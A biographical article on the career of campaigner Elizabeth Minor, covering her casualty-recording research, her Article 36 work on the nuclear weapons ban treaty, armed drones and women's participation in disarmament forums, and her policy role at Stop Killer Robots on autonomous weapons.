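# The Career of Elizabeth Minor, from Casualty Recording to Autonomous Weapons Policy

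## Who is Elizabeth Minor, and where has she worked?

Elizabeth Minor is a British researcher and campaigner who works on weapons law and the protection of civilians in armed conflict. Since August 2025 she has been Head of Policy at Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. She spent roughly the previous decade at Article 36, a small British organisation that tries to reduce the harm weapons do. Before that, she worked on how people document deaths in war, at the think tank Oxford Research Group and its Every Casualty programme.

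Most of the public facts about her career come from employers' web pages and from contributor profiles on sites she has written for. The fullest account is her entry on the Stop Killer Robots coalition's staff page, *About Us*. Two older profiles, the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Elizabeth Minor* and Just Security's *Elizabeth Minor*, still list her as an adviser at Article 36, a job she has left. *Elizabeth Minor*, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives her new title. The profiles agree about where she worked, but they include few dates, and none is an independent account. Colleagues' descriptions can also overstate her role. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action and had her on its board from 2016 to 2021, called her a "co-recipient" of the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, but the prize went to an organisation, the International Campaign to Abolish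 Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Stop Killer Robots describes her more accurately as part of ICAN's campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### Education and Oxford Research Group

Minor has a BA in history from University College London and an MSc in comparative politics from the London School of Economics, where she specialised in conflict studies. Her biographies do not give the year of either degree.

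Her first known employer in the field, Oxford Research Group, was a charity that studied non-violent ways of resolving conflicts. The anti-war activist Scilla Elworthy founded the group, which was active from 1982 to 2020, according to the LSE's archive catalogue. It kept its name when it moved to London in 2006. In 2007 it started the Every Casualty project, according to Birmingham City University's *Every Casualty*. The project promoted casualty recording, which means documenting conflict deaths individually or by incident and publishing the record. A recorder typically tries to establish each victim's name, age and sex, the date and place of death, the weapon and who used it.

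Minor was the principal researcher on a two-year study of how organisations do this work, published in 2012 as *Towards the Recording of Every Casualty*. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a publicly funded body in Washington, funded the study with a grant made in 2010. USIP's *Counting Every Casualty Worldwide* describes her presenting the results there on 22 October 2012 to an invited audience that included military personnel, State Department officials and foreign diplomats. She was therefore at Oxford Research Group by 2012 and quite possibly from 2010, though her biographies don't include a starting date.

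Both Stop Killer Robots and the Forum on the Arms Trade credit her with launching the project's international network of casualty recorders. The launch date is slightly uncertain. Every Casualty Counts' *Ten year report* (2026) dates the network to 2009, but USIP describes its 2010 grant as funding to "initiate and develop" it. An informal group may have existed before the grant paid for a formal one. The network, now called the Casualty Recorders Network, has 63 members.

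Every Casualty left Oxford Research Group in 2014 and became an independent organisation, Every Casualty Worldwide. *The UN and Casualty Recording* (Beswick and Minor, 2014), published that April, still listed Minor as Senior Research Officer in Oxford Research Group's Every Casualty Programme. By May 2015 she was at Article 36, so if she worked for the independent organisation at all, it was probably for a year or less. The organisation was renamed Every Casualty Counts in 2021, so biographies that place Minor there under that name use one it adopted years after she left.

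### Article 36

Minor joined Article 36 between April 2014 and May 2015, a range drawn from other documents because her biographies do not give the year. The earliest dated evidence of her work there is Article 36's *Presentation to NPT side event on Banning Nuclear Weapons*, which records an event on 13 May 2015 at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In an email from the same month, which the campaigner Alice Slater reposted, Minor signed herself "Researcher, Article 36". Her title was adviser by December 2017, when the magazine *Arms Control Today* published her article *Missing Voices*, and she kept that title until she left.

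The organisation takes its name from article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether each new weapon they acquire would break international law. Minor has explained the name by saying that campaigners end up doing much of the scrutiny that governments ought to do. Article 36 is a not-for-profit company with a small staff, mostly in the UK. Its funders have included the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, an arms control unit of the British government and the AI company DeepMind, and it describes its work as independent of them. Richard Moyes, one of its two directors, told a UK parliamentary committee that he had begun in landmine clearance before moving to treaties and policy.

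An adviser in a group of this size does several jobs that a larger organisation would divide among departments, as Minor did in her 2015 work on who attends disarmament meetings. Article 36 gathered data on attendance and speeches at thirteen international forums between 2010 and 2014, relying heavily on records that another NGO, Reaching Critical Will, had collected. Minor turned the data into papers. She presented some of the findings to people attending the NPT conference, emailed the paper to fellow campaigners and asked them to contribute to a second round of research. That October Article 36 published her *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015). Two years later she used the same data in *Missing Voices*, adding recommendations to governments, such as formal national policies on the balance of men and women in delegations.

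The May 2015 event also involved a more technical paper, a table by Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will that listed activities connected with nuclear weapons, such as production, testing, transit and possession, and showed which existing treaties prohibited each one and for whom. Minor explained the gaps in these prohibitions to the audience. Article 36 described the table as a summary tool for states and organisations, and said explicitly that it was not a comprehensive legal analysis. A short document like this can help diplomats from small delegations, who cover many subjects and may not have a specialist lawyer available.

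Minor was also a visiting research scholar at O.P. Jindal Global University in India, where she taught a course on international disarmament law, and an honorary associate at the University of Liverpool. Stop Killer Robots lists both posts without dates. Her connection to Liverpool may come from her drone research, since the university's repository holds *The Europeanisation of the Armed Drone* (Mair, Minor and Holder, 2017), an article about the spread of armed drones among European states.

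### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons became one of Minor's main subjects at Article 36. In *Diplomatic Processes on Killer Robots* (2020), a podcast interview with the Australian disarmament group SafeGround, she described how they work. The system processes sensor data from its surroundings and fires if the result matches a set target profile. The person who activated it cannot be sure exactly when or where it will fire, or what it will hit. States disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Some count only futuristic machines with something like intentions of their own, while others include weapons already in service that fire automatically on a sensor reading.

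Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control over weapons. People would have to understand what a weapon will do, limit it, and answer for each use of force. The limits would cover where a weapon operates, how long it runs and what kinds of target it may strike. Article 36 has put the phrase "meaningful human control" to governments since about 2013. Minor told SafeGround that most states could agree early on to some form of human control or oversight, because that might amount to no more than a person approving a machine's suggestion. The word "meaningful" is more difficult because states then have to discuss how much control is enough. She added that the United States opposed the word "control" altogether and preferred "human judgment".

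Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty based in Geneva. The CCW does not cover weapons of mass destruction. Its members restrict or ban particular types of weapon by adding protocols. There were five protocols when Minor gave the interview, and a sixth could deal with autonomous weapons. For the first three years, the talks were exploratory meetings with invited experts. In 2016 the member states set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017 and was meeting for about ten or more days a year. Many of its participants are diplomats who already handle disarmament in Geneva, joined by officials, lawyers and military specialists from their capitals.

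The GGE's task is to recommend what the CCW's members should do. One possible outcome is a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it. The group could also settle for a political declaration or a compendium of good military practice, neither of which would be legally binding.

The main obstacle is that the CCW works by consensus, so any member state can block a proposal. Russia has used this rule even on procedural matters, as in 2019, when states argued at length over how many days the group should meet the following year. In December 2021 a CCW review conference, a larger meeting held every five years, ended without agreement on regulating autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK, in a news release titled *Geneva*, attributed the failure chiefly to opposition from Russia and the United States. Amnesty belongs to Stop Killer Robots, so it was not a neutral observer,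 but the consensus rule does allow two states to block an agreement.

The justification for the rule is that the CCW's members include the countries that regard themselves as the major military powers, and a treaty those countries have accepted would bind the states most likely to build the weapons. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere. They produced the Arms Trade Treaty through the UN General Assembly, and the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions through separate conferences that willing governments convened. A treaty made that way can be stricter, but it starts without some of the countries that matter most.

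NGOs can attend the meetings and speak when the chair gives them the floor, but only states can join or block a consensus. In November 2019, for instance, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), as the coalition then called itself, addressed a CCW meeting and called for a prohibition on weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data without meaningful human control. Campaigners do much of their remaining work outside the formal sessions, at side events, in conversations with delegations, or at home with their own governments. Minor did some of this in Britain. While at Article 36, she was one of five signatories of a letter to the UK government on behalf of the British campaign's steering committee (Cole, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022). An NGO proposal gets into a treaty only if a government adopts it, which is one reason groups like Article 36 put so much effort into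 giving diplomats phrases and draft structures they can use.

### Stop Killer Robots

A group of NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly the next year. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. Moyes, of Article 36, later coordinated it until 2024, and Nicole van Rooijen joined from the International Committee of the Red Cross as executive director in January 2025. The coalition told the 2019 CCW meeting that it had more than 130 member organisations in 60 countries. It now reports more than 300 member organisations, with members and academic partners in over 75 countries.

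The coalition campaigns for a treaty and against what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which machines reduce people to data and then act on them, at worst by killing them. Its work therefore covers policing and border control as well as war. A steering committee of twelve NGOs, including Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, makes the main decisions. Minor had thus worked within the coalition for years, as a specialist at a member organisation, before she joined its staff in August 2025.

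The coalition is a registered association in Geneva whose staff work remotely from several continents. Minor works from London, and her job covers policy development, research and advocacy in international forums. She does not necessarily write or deliver everything the coalition issues. Yanitra Kumaraguru, for example, delivered its statement to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament in October 2025, two months after Minor started (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

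## What did her research on casualty recording find?

Minor found that people can make useful records of deaths even during intense fighting or under a repressive government. She is the only named author of her main work on the subject, the paper *Towards the Recording of Every Casualty* (October 2012). For it, she surveyed forty organisations and individuals that recorded conflict deaths, which she called the largest study of the practice she knew of. She argued from the survey that all such recording has some use, even when it is incomplete. The survey is good evidence of how recorders work, but weaker evidence of how much their records achieve.

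Hamit Dardagan and John Sloboda, who ran the Every Casualty programme, directed the project with academics at Royal Holloway and King's College London. The Swiss foreign ministry and USIP shared the cost. The team also produced *Good Practice in Conflict Casualty Recording*, a collection of more detailed papers for practitioners. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, credits the collection to Minor, Sloboda and Dardagan, and used the collection's definition of casualty recording in its 2016 yearbook.

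### How the survey worked

The team chose which recorders to include using the definition of armed conflict from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project. The program defines a conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Some of the forty recorders also covered other kinds of armed violence, but the study focused on their conflict work.

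The recorders covered conflicts in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. Almost all were civil society groups, most had fewer than twenty people, and most recorded wars within a single state. Some worked in the conflict zone and others from abroad. A few were still recording deaths from wars that had ended. The team asked them about their definitions, sources, checking methods, obstacles and audiences, and about how others used their work.

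Some recorders worked in serious danger, so the team promised all of them anonymity and removed even the names of their countries. As a result, readers can't trace a reported success to a particular group and check it with the court or agency concerned.

### Recording deaths and estimating them

Minor's definition of casualty recording requires at least the date and place of each incident, the number of people killed and the type of violence, which usually means the weapon. Names are not required. The recorder must also apply a consistent method and keep track of sources, but may delay publishing anything that would endanger someone.

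A recorder may cover only civilians, one region or one type of weapon, provided the record is as complete as possible within those limits. Minor's study covered only deaths, although most of the forty groups recorded injuries too.

A recorder's total is a count of the deaths on the list. Researchers estimating casualties might instead ask a sample of households who has died and then scale the answers up to the whole population. An estimate can therefore include deaths that nobody reported, but it does not list the victims. A record can be checked entry by entry, but it leaves out every death its sources missed.

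Casualty totals from recorders and from surveys can differ widely. According to USIP, when Minor presented her study in Washington, the analyst Raeed Jarrar pointed out that figures for casualties in Iraq since 2003, which came from both recorders and surveys, ranged from 10,000 to one million.

### Five approaches

Minor sorted the recorders' methods into five approaches.

| Approach | Main sources | Conditions | Certainty | Uses that recorders reported |
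|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Media, social media, NGO and official records | During or after conflict, from any country; works badly where information is restricted | Depends on the documents; often an undercount during conflict | Humanitarian planning, trend analysis, background for courts |
| Documents with local corroboration | The same documents, plus some checks by field workers or contacts | Useful where contacts can reach areas that the media can't | Higher for the cases checked locally | Community early warning, monitoring of policies and conflict parties |
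| On-the-ground network | Local organisations, paid workers or volunteers | Can operate discreetly in repressive places; needs a great deal of trust | Depends on the network and on how well the recorder reconfirms reports | Humanitarian assessment, compensation, legal submissions |
| Multiple source investigation | All available documents, plus families and eyewitnesses | Mostly after conflict; probably needs some political freedom | High, with many details about each death | Memorials, court evidence, war benefits |
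| Identification of unknown victims | Human remains, DNA and other forensic evidence, families' accounts | After conflict, with the state's permission | High on identity and cause of death | Answers for families, legal cases, truth commissions |

Choosing a recording method partly means choosing between speed and certainty. Some recorders who used only documents could log an incident within 24 hours, fast enough for an aid agency deciding where to send people. A group that interviews families and witnesses about every death is more likely to need weeks.

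Politics also limits which methods recorders can use. Groups that identified unknown victims couldn't properly exhume graves without official permission, and often met hostility from the state even after getting it. One group that did multiple source investigations had to do some of its work secretly. Network-based recorders sometimes worked from another country to protect their data, but they still needed people in their home country whom witnesses trusted.

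Minor argued that the approaches build on each other. Investigators can later use a list of incidents compiled from news reports during a war to decide where to look, and their findings can help forensic teams search for the missing. For this reason she described a scale of certainty and rejected a simple division between "verified" and "unverified" deaths. She also explained the range of approaches in a video, which Article 36's *The spectrum of casualty recording* recommends as an overview.

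### An example: two news reports of three deaths

Minor gave the example of two news agencies independently reporting that three people died in a certain place on a certain date. A recorder would first have to check that the reports were independent. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, warns in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) that several media outlets may carry the same agency's story. Two newspapers repeating one Reuters report would count as a single source.

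The example gives only the date, place and number, so the recorder would also need the type of violence. If both agencies described an airstrike, the entry would meet Minor's minimum. It could go on a map at once, help an aid agency judge which areas were dangerous, or add to an analysis of airstrikes over time. A court could use it as background or as a reason to investigate.

A family could not learn from it whether their relative was among the three. Someone would have to find the names, usually by talking to witnesses and relatives and checking hospital or death records. If nobody could recognise the bodies, forensic specialists might need to compare DNA. A prosecutor would need further evidence, including evidence of who carried out the strike and whether the dead were civilians. Even with a very detailed casualty record, a court would still have to assess the evidence and decide whether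 anyone broke the law.

Other recorders would require more evidence before including the incident. OHCHR generally wants two additional independent sources for each piece of information, or one if the original source is reliable and has first-hand knowledge. UN human rights staff in Afghanistan, whose work Minor studied later, treated media reports only as leads. The two news reports could therefore be enough for an entry in a documents-only database, but the staff in Afghanistan would have used them only to start an investigation.

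### Good practice and the duties of states

From the recorders' experience, Minor drew up seven features of an effective recording system. The recorder:

1. is impartial and reliable, and outsiders can see this;
2. publishes clear definitions and rules about which deaths it includes;
3. explains its method and checks information in several stages;
4. has connections with local communities;
5. uses more than one source;
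6. publishes details of incidents or individuals as well as totals;
7. corrects old entries and adds new information to them.

Using several sources helps partly because they provide different information. Relatives may know a victim's profession but not the exact cause of death, which a hospital can supply. A military press release may be accurate about the weapon but less trustworthy about whether the victim was a fighter.

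Not every group had all seven features. Some were openly political, though they still needed professional data that others would accept. Just over half shared detailed lists or planned to. Others lacked the time or technical skills, or feared that publishing would put people at risk.

Her main recommendation was that states taking part in a conflict should collect all the information they can about the people killed, publish it where safe and share it with recorders. Soldiers are sometimes the only witnesses to a death. She also asked states to fund recorders, support those under threat and include casualty records in truth and reconciliation processes. Recorders told her that public support from foreign diplomats had discouraged people from carrying out threats. State funding was more awkward because it would make recorders in some countries look partisan.

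Minor held states ultimately responsible for recording casualties, but did not want them to be the only recorders, because a government fighting a war has reasons to hide or distort its figures. Recorders said that officials feared compensation claims, damage to the state's image and discouraging their soldiers. Still, one government had responded to a group's well-publicised database by releasing its own statistics, using the group's standards.

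Moyes (2012) announced the paper on Article 36's website in *Comprehensive new study shows casualty recording can and must be done*, and wrote that states have an obligation to record all deaths in war. The paper only proposed that recording *should be* an internationally accepted obligation.

### Is all recording useful?

Minor's broadest claim, that all kinds of casualty record are useful, depends heavily on what recorders said about their own work. They told her that courts, UN agencies and governments had used their data, but she did not run a matching survey of those users to find out what difference the data made. The forty recorders were not a random sample, and a study of recorders is unlikely to include many people who tried to keep a record and gave up. She also reported that many groups concentrated on producing data without making sure that it had an effect. The survey therefore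 shows only that many kinds of record can be useful.

Most groups that relied on documents during a conflict told her that their figures were an undercount or a baseline. She replied that a baseline still shows patterns across places and periods, and that later investigators can add to it.

Documents disappear and witnesses forget, so there is a strong case for preserving information. Using a baseline to find patterns, however, depends on fairly even coverage. If reporters leave a district, recorded deaths there may fall while actual deaths rise. Minor acknowledged that media coverage varies by place and recommended combining sources, which reduces the problem but can't remove it where nobody is able to report.

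Records can also do harm. At the Washington event, Jorge Restrepo, who directed a conflict research centre in Colombia, warned that casualty data could add to tension after a war, especially if families expected compensation. One recorder in Minor's survey worried about people learning that a neighbour might have been involved in war crimes when there was no other process to deal with it.

In its later advice, OHCHR gives more weight to such drawbacks. It agrees that each documented piece of information is useful, but advises organisations to consider whether other work would protect people better, and to consider stopping if they have too few sources. OHCHR itself stopped trying to produce casualty figures for Syria because it couldn't get enough reliable information.

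### The United Nations study

In Minor's next large study, *The UN and Casualty Recording*, she and Beswick reported that the UN recorded casualties systematically in very few places. The study was part of a joint project with the charity Action on Armed Violence, which studied casualty recording by states.

They interviewed 24 UN staff from twelve UN bodies in New York and Geneva, many of them recommended by other interviewees. Most wanted details about casualties, especially location, age and sex, and found totals alone less useful. Yet they often didn't know whether anyone in the UN was collecting such details, or where they were kept. Some said that in the case of Syria, totals alone had not led states to act consistently.

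Afghanistan was the main exception. The UN mission's human rights unit had been recording civilian deaths and injuries there since 2007. Staff in regional offices investigated possible incidents, visited the site when they could, and looked for confirmation from three types of source. A team in Kabul checked the results. The unit then raised patterns of harm privately with the armed forces responsible and published reports twice a year.

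Beswick and Minor found some evidence that the unit's work saved lives. In 2008 the unit showed that the NATO-led force had given an incorrect account of an airstrike in Shindand, and interviewees said the unit's evidence contributed to a change in the rules on airstrikes. The unit's data showed fewer civilian casualties from airstrikes afterwards. In 2012, after a strike on a home in Logar province caused many casualties, the force restricted air attacks on civilian homes to cases of self-defence, as a last resort. The unit had recorded no similar incident since.

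The UN's records were only one possible cause of these changes. The Afghan government, NGOs and an angry public also pressured the NATO-led force, which was willing to consider changes and later tracked the harm it caused. Much of the case study came from thirteen current and former members of the unit describing their own work. Beswick and Minor also spoke to six people from other organisations in Afghanistan, but they had to cancel a visit to Kabul for security reasons and couldn't interview the NATO-led force. They noted that the unit had most success with the side that by then caused a minority of the harm. The unit had no comparable dialogue with the Taliban.

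The Afghan system also departed from one of Minor's seven features. The unit published totals, trends and selected cases, but never its full list of incidents. It wanted to protect its sources and to avoid arguments over individual cases that would distract from patterns of harm. Beswick and Minor thought this defensible for a UN mission trying to change military behaviour, and suggested that a national organisation or truth commission might produce the complete public record later.

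They recommended common UN standards and a clear decision about who should record, but left open whether one body should do it everywhere. In *Casualty Recording*, Breau, a professor of international law, called the two 2014 reports the first studies of their kind, but went further and said a UN body with global responsibility was essential. The joint recommendations with Action on Armed Violence included recording injuries as well as deaths, according to Every Casualty Counts' *Oxford Research Group and Action on Armed Violence joint recommendations*.

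### The network, Airwars and later UN work

In her 2012 paper, Minor calls the Casualty Recorders Network by an earlier name, the International Practitioner Network. She thanked participants at a September 2011 conference for inspiring her account of the minimum facts in a casualty record.

One purpose of the network was to agree on common standards. Every Casualty published *Standards for Casualty Recording* in November 2016, when Minor was already at Article 36. Airwars (2022) describes her as a key contributor but does not say what she contributed. The standards are still used as a reference. A UN special rapporteur cited them in a 2025 report on documenting serious human rights violations, according to Every Casualty Counts' *ECC Cited in UN report by Special Rapporteur*.

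Minor served on the Airwars board until 2021. During that time, she chaired the board and a separate advisory board as a volunteer. She also led work on a policy to reduce secondary trauma, the psychological harm that constant exposure to other people's suffering can cause staff.

Airwars' records provide some of the evidence, missing from the 2012 survey, that casualty records are used. OHCHR reported in 2023 that they had been the basis for more than 70 per cent of internal US inquiries into civilian casualties from air strikes in Syria and Iraq since 2014, as quoted in Airwars' *New UN Human Rights Council study emphasises importance of casualty recording*. This figure shows that an outside group's records can lead a military to investigate, but not what the inquiries concluded.

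OHCHR's 2019 guidance gave UN staff and other recorders a common method. To Minor's four facts it adds the victim's legal status in armed conflict and the alleged perpetrator, and it recommends counting a death when there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened as described. A footnote cites Minor's 2012 paper on definitions, part of the companion collection, as a review of existing practice. The citation shows that OHCHR knew her work, but not that she shaped the guidance, which OHCHR says drew on its own experience, consultations and a wider reading of the literature.

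In a May 2023 report, OHCHR recommended that states set up recording systems and report publicly on all casualties believed to result from hostilities or violence. Nineteen states and observers supported the report's findings at the Human Rights Council that July, and only Venezuela objected. Airwars noted at the time that Britain's Ministry of Defence was still refusing to disclose how it recorded casualties in the war against Islamic State.

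## What did she work on at Article 36 besides autonomous weapons?

Apart from autonomous weapons, Minor's best documented work at Article 36 was on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments negotiated at the United Nations in 2017. She also worked on armed drones and studied who takes part in disarmament meetings. Article 36 published much of this under its own name, so her share is often hard to tell from her colleagues'.

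### What the nuclear ban treaty requires

The treaty bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it and requires them to help people the weapons have already harmed. Under Article 6, each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction affected by nuclear use or testing, and provide for their social and economic inclusion. It must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated land. Article 7 requires all members to cooperate and those "in a position to do so" to give technical, material or financial help. Members that have used or tested nuclear weapons have a specific duty to assist.

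The main duties therefore depend on where the victims and the contamination are. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, has joined the treaty and must look after its own survivors, while Russia has not joined and has no duty to them under it.

The damage usually can't be fully repaired, but *Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* (2019), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, lists practical steps. Governments can screen people for diseases linked to fallout and treat them. They can also remove, seal or fence off contaminated soil, or add potassium, which plants absorb in place of radioactive material.

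### Minor's case for the treaty

Minor argued for such duties two years before the negotiations. According to Article 36, she told the audience at the May 2015 NPT event that survivors had no specific international framework for seeking help from their governments. She accepted that a legal framework would not guarantee adequate help, and warned that some states with particular obligations to survivors might stay away from the talks.

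She later wrote two articles about the treaty for the ICRC's blog. In *Towards a humanitarian ban on nuclear weapons* (2016), she argued that a ban was worth negotiating with or without the nuclear-armed states, because countries that have the weapons or rely on an ally's could block any process that depended on their participation. Arguments about deterrence start from those countries' security interests. If governments instead discussed what a detonation does to people, she reasoned, those countries would have to justify their position.

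Her example was Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. In 2012 it declined to sign a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Atomic bomb survivors, members of parliament and the mayor of Nagasaki criticised the government, and in 2013 it signed. Public pressure clearly had some effect, but signing a statement required little of Japan, which kept its American protection and has not joined the treaty. Minor thought the humanitarian argument had arguably not yet had much effect on domestic politics in the nuclear-armed states.

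Her second article, *The prohibition of nuclear weapons* (2017), came out a few months after states adopted the nuclear ban treaty. She traced the treaty's Articles 6 and 7 to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which already dealt with victims and with clearing explosives. The nuclear treaty extended the clearance duty to toxic contamination, but its section on victims is less detailed than the cluster munitions treaty's.

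Minor expected the new duties to influence countries outside the treaty too. She pointed out that the United States had become the largest donor to mine clearance without joining the mine ban, though this does not show that the ban caused it to donate. She urged states to assess victims' needs before their first meeting, and said that victims had so far had little say in shaping the duties. She thought the fifty ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect might take one or two years. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, more than three years after she wrote.

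### The 2017 negotiations

In May 2017 the president of the negotiating conference released a draft treaty. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Article 36 responded with a joint paper that named Minor and the Harvard lawyer Bonnie Docherty as contacts. They objected that the draft's article on the environment gave affected states rights but no clear duties. They wanted the treaty to make those states primarily responsible for the clean-up and to require other members to help. A shorter Article 36 briefing, *Environmental remediation in the nuclear weapons ban treaty*, gave Minor as its only contact and suggested that states that had used or tested nuclear weapons could accept extra duties. The final treaty includes all of these provisions.

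According to Stop Killer Robots, Minor and her colleagues "successfully push[ed]" for the provisions at the negotiating conferences. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Understanding victim assistance and environmental remediation* (2018) gives a leading role to the clinic's own team and to advocates from Article 36, Mines Action Canada and Pace University. Both accounts come from interested parties. They are plausible because the final text closely matches the campaigners' requests, but several governments wanted the same provisions.

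ICAN had more than 400 member organisations by 2016, and Article 36 sat on its international steering group. So Minor worked for one of the organisations leading the coalition when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

She kept working on Articles 6 and 7 after the treaty took effect. In 2021, she and Matthew Bolton of Pace University wrote a review of the continuing harm from nuclear weapons. Article 36 submitted *Implementing Articles 6 and 7 on victim assistance, environmental remediation* (2022) to the members' first meeting in June 2022. The ICRC's *The obligation to assist victims and remediate the environment* cites that paper. *Statement to the TPNW MSP on victim assistance, environmental remediation* (Minor, 2022) records that Docherty read out a joint statement at the meeting for seven organisations. In September 2023, Minor presented ICAN's recommendations on national implementation to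 the members' working group, according to *Presentation to TPNW intersessional working group on articles 6 and 7* (2023).

### Should the bombed countries pay?

The main objection to Article 6 is that it gives primary responsibility to affected states, which often did not detonate the weapons. The legal scholar Anna Hood, in *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it* (2023), showed that this issue divided the 2017 conference largely between richer and poorer countries. Switzerland, New Zealand and Sweden wanted affected states to have primary responsibility, as did ICAN, Mines Action Canada and Docherty. Egypt, Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia and many others wanted it to fall on the states that had used or tested the weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, called it "inequitable and ineffective" to shift the whole burden to states that had not caused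 the damage.

Hood argued that the states that used the weapons often have more money and better knowledge of the damage. She also feared that the treaty would make it harder to establish the history of the tests, and would add to a pattern of rich countries escaping responsibility for harm they cause in poor ones.

Supporters reply that affected states are closest to the victims, have authority over their own territory, and already have a duty under human rights law to protect their people. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the treaty shares the work through Article 7, lets poorer states meet their duties gradually, and allows them to seek redress from whoever detonated the weapons. Some supporters also argued that duties on the states that used the weapons would be illusory, but Hood disputes this.

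The reply is persuasive about who should run a clinic or fence off a test site, but much less so about who should pay. The special duty to assist binds only states that join the treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. For now, the money has to come from affected countries, other members, or voluntary donations. The negotiators could have had affected states deliver the help while stating that the countries that caused the damage owed the cost. That still would not have bound countries outside the treaty, but it would have answered the poorer states' complaint about fairness.

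### Armed drones

In October 2018, Article 36 published two papers on armed drones, *Drones in the use of force: A way forward* and *Approaches to technology and policy*. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists both among works Minor co-wrote or contributed to, but does not specify her role in either, so her share in their proposals is unknown. She and Alex Holder are named on *Briefing on drones for states attending UN General Assembly First Committee 2018*, published that September as part of a collaboration with the University of Liverpool.

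The papers deal with remotely operated drones. A person decides when these drones fire, so the main worry about autonomous weapons, that a machine selects the target, does not arise in the same way. Article 36 was concerned about how drones change a government's decision to use force at all. Drones can watch an area for long periods and attack without risking a pilot's life, which makes it easier for a government to carry out airstrikes where it might otherwise have held back.

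Article 36 reported that by 2018 at least 14 countries had probably carried out drone strikes, and about 24 had armed drones. Some governments had used them for counterterrorism outside areas of armed conflict. To justify the strikes, they had stretched legal ideas such as how imminent an attack must be before a state may act in self-defence. People living under drones described constant anxiety and insomnia, and changed how they held weddings and funerals or shopped for food.

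Article 36 proposed an international process to set limits on how states may use drones, beginning with a broad discussion and leading to formal standards. These could cover the scope of military use and surveillance, the rights of victims, the recording of casualties, and openness about strikes. Article 36 did not specify whether the result should be a treaty or a political commitment. It thought a feasible response probably lay between a complete ban and controls on the spread of drones.

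The existing international effort was much narrower. In 2016, 53 states endorsed a declaration led by the United States on the export and later use of armed drones. Article 36 objected that the declaration left out current users and countries that made their own drones, and was uneasy about the leading role of the United States, whose drone strikes had caused the most concern.

Article 36 compared earlier weapons agreements to show what limits on drones might look like. Some agreements try to keep weapons from certain users, and others ban an entire category, such as anti-personnel mines. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use where civilians are concentrated. Article 36 suggested that states might want to limit drones in a similar way, by place or context. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons had largely considered only armed conflict, but Article 36 warned states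 not to do the same with drones, because drone strikes had blurred the boundary between war and policing.

Some states, including Britain, have argued that existing law is enough to govern drones. Article 36 answered that states broadly agreed the law applied to drones, but a few disputed what it required, and the harm had continued. It also conceded that much of the criticism of drone strikes applied equally to other counterterrorism tactics. A government that reads self-defence loosely could send a piloted aircraft instead. The better argument for separate rules is that drones make some strikes possible, or at least much more frequent.

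In 2018 Article 36 described drones as a relatively marginal part of the use of force worldwide. The war in Ukraine has made that description out of date. Because the papers focus on counterterrorism, they offer less guidance on drones used in large numbers between two armies.

### Who is missing from disarmament meetings?

Minor's research on attendance at disarmament meetings ended with a longer report, *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* (2016). Article 36 names her as the report's author in *Disarmament and development* (2016). The October 2015 paper on women has no named author, but Article 36's website announced it under Minor's byline. Norway's foreign ministry funded the project.

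The thirteen forums covered most of the field:

- **Nuclear weapons:** the NPT, meetings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and the conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** the two conventions that ban them.
- **Conventional weapons:** the CCW, the mine ban, the cluster munitions convention, the Arms Trade Treaty, and the UN Programme of Action on small arms.
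- **General forums:** the General Assembly's First Committee, the Conference on Disarmament, and the UN Disarmament Commission.

The researchers counted women by looking for titles such as "Mrs" or "Mme" on official participant lists, and assumed that the first person on each delegation's list was its head. For *Missing Voices*, Minor compared the results with figures for the 2017 nuclear ban talks.

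| State delegations | Thirteen forums, 2010–14 (average) | Nuclear ban talks, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates who were women | About a quarter | 31% |
| Statements given by women | Less than a fifth | 29% |
| Delegations led by women | 15% | 15% |
| Delegations made up only of men | Almost half | 31% |

Of the 195 countries and territories in the 2010–14 data, 160 sent more men than women on average, and another five sent no women. Only ten sent equal numbers. NGOs did better, but men still made up more than half of their delegates.

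The figures for attendance are more reliable than those for speaking. Minor couldn't use the data on who spoke for states at six of the thirteen forums, because the sex of too many speakers was unknown. The attendance figures are imperfect too, because some people listed may not have come. The share of delegations led by women is uncertain. The 2016 report put it at around a fifth, while the 2015 paper and *Missing Voices* put it at 15%. Errors of this size would not change the finding that men heavily outnumbered women.

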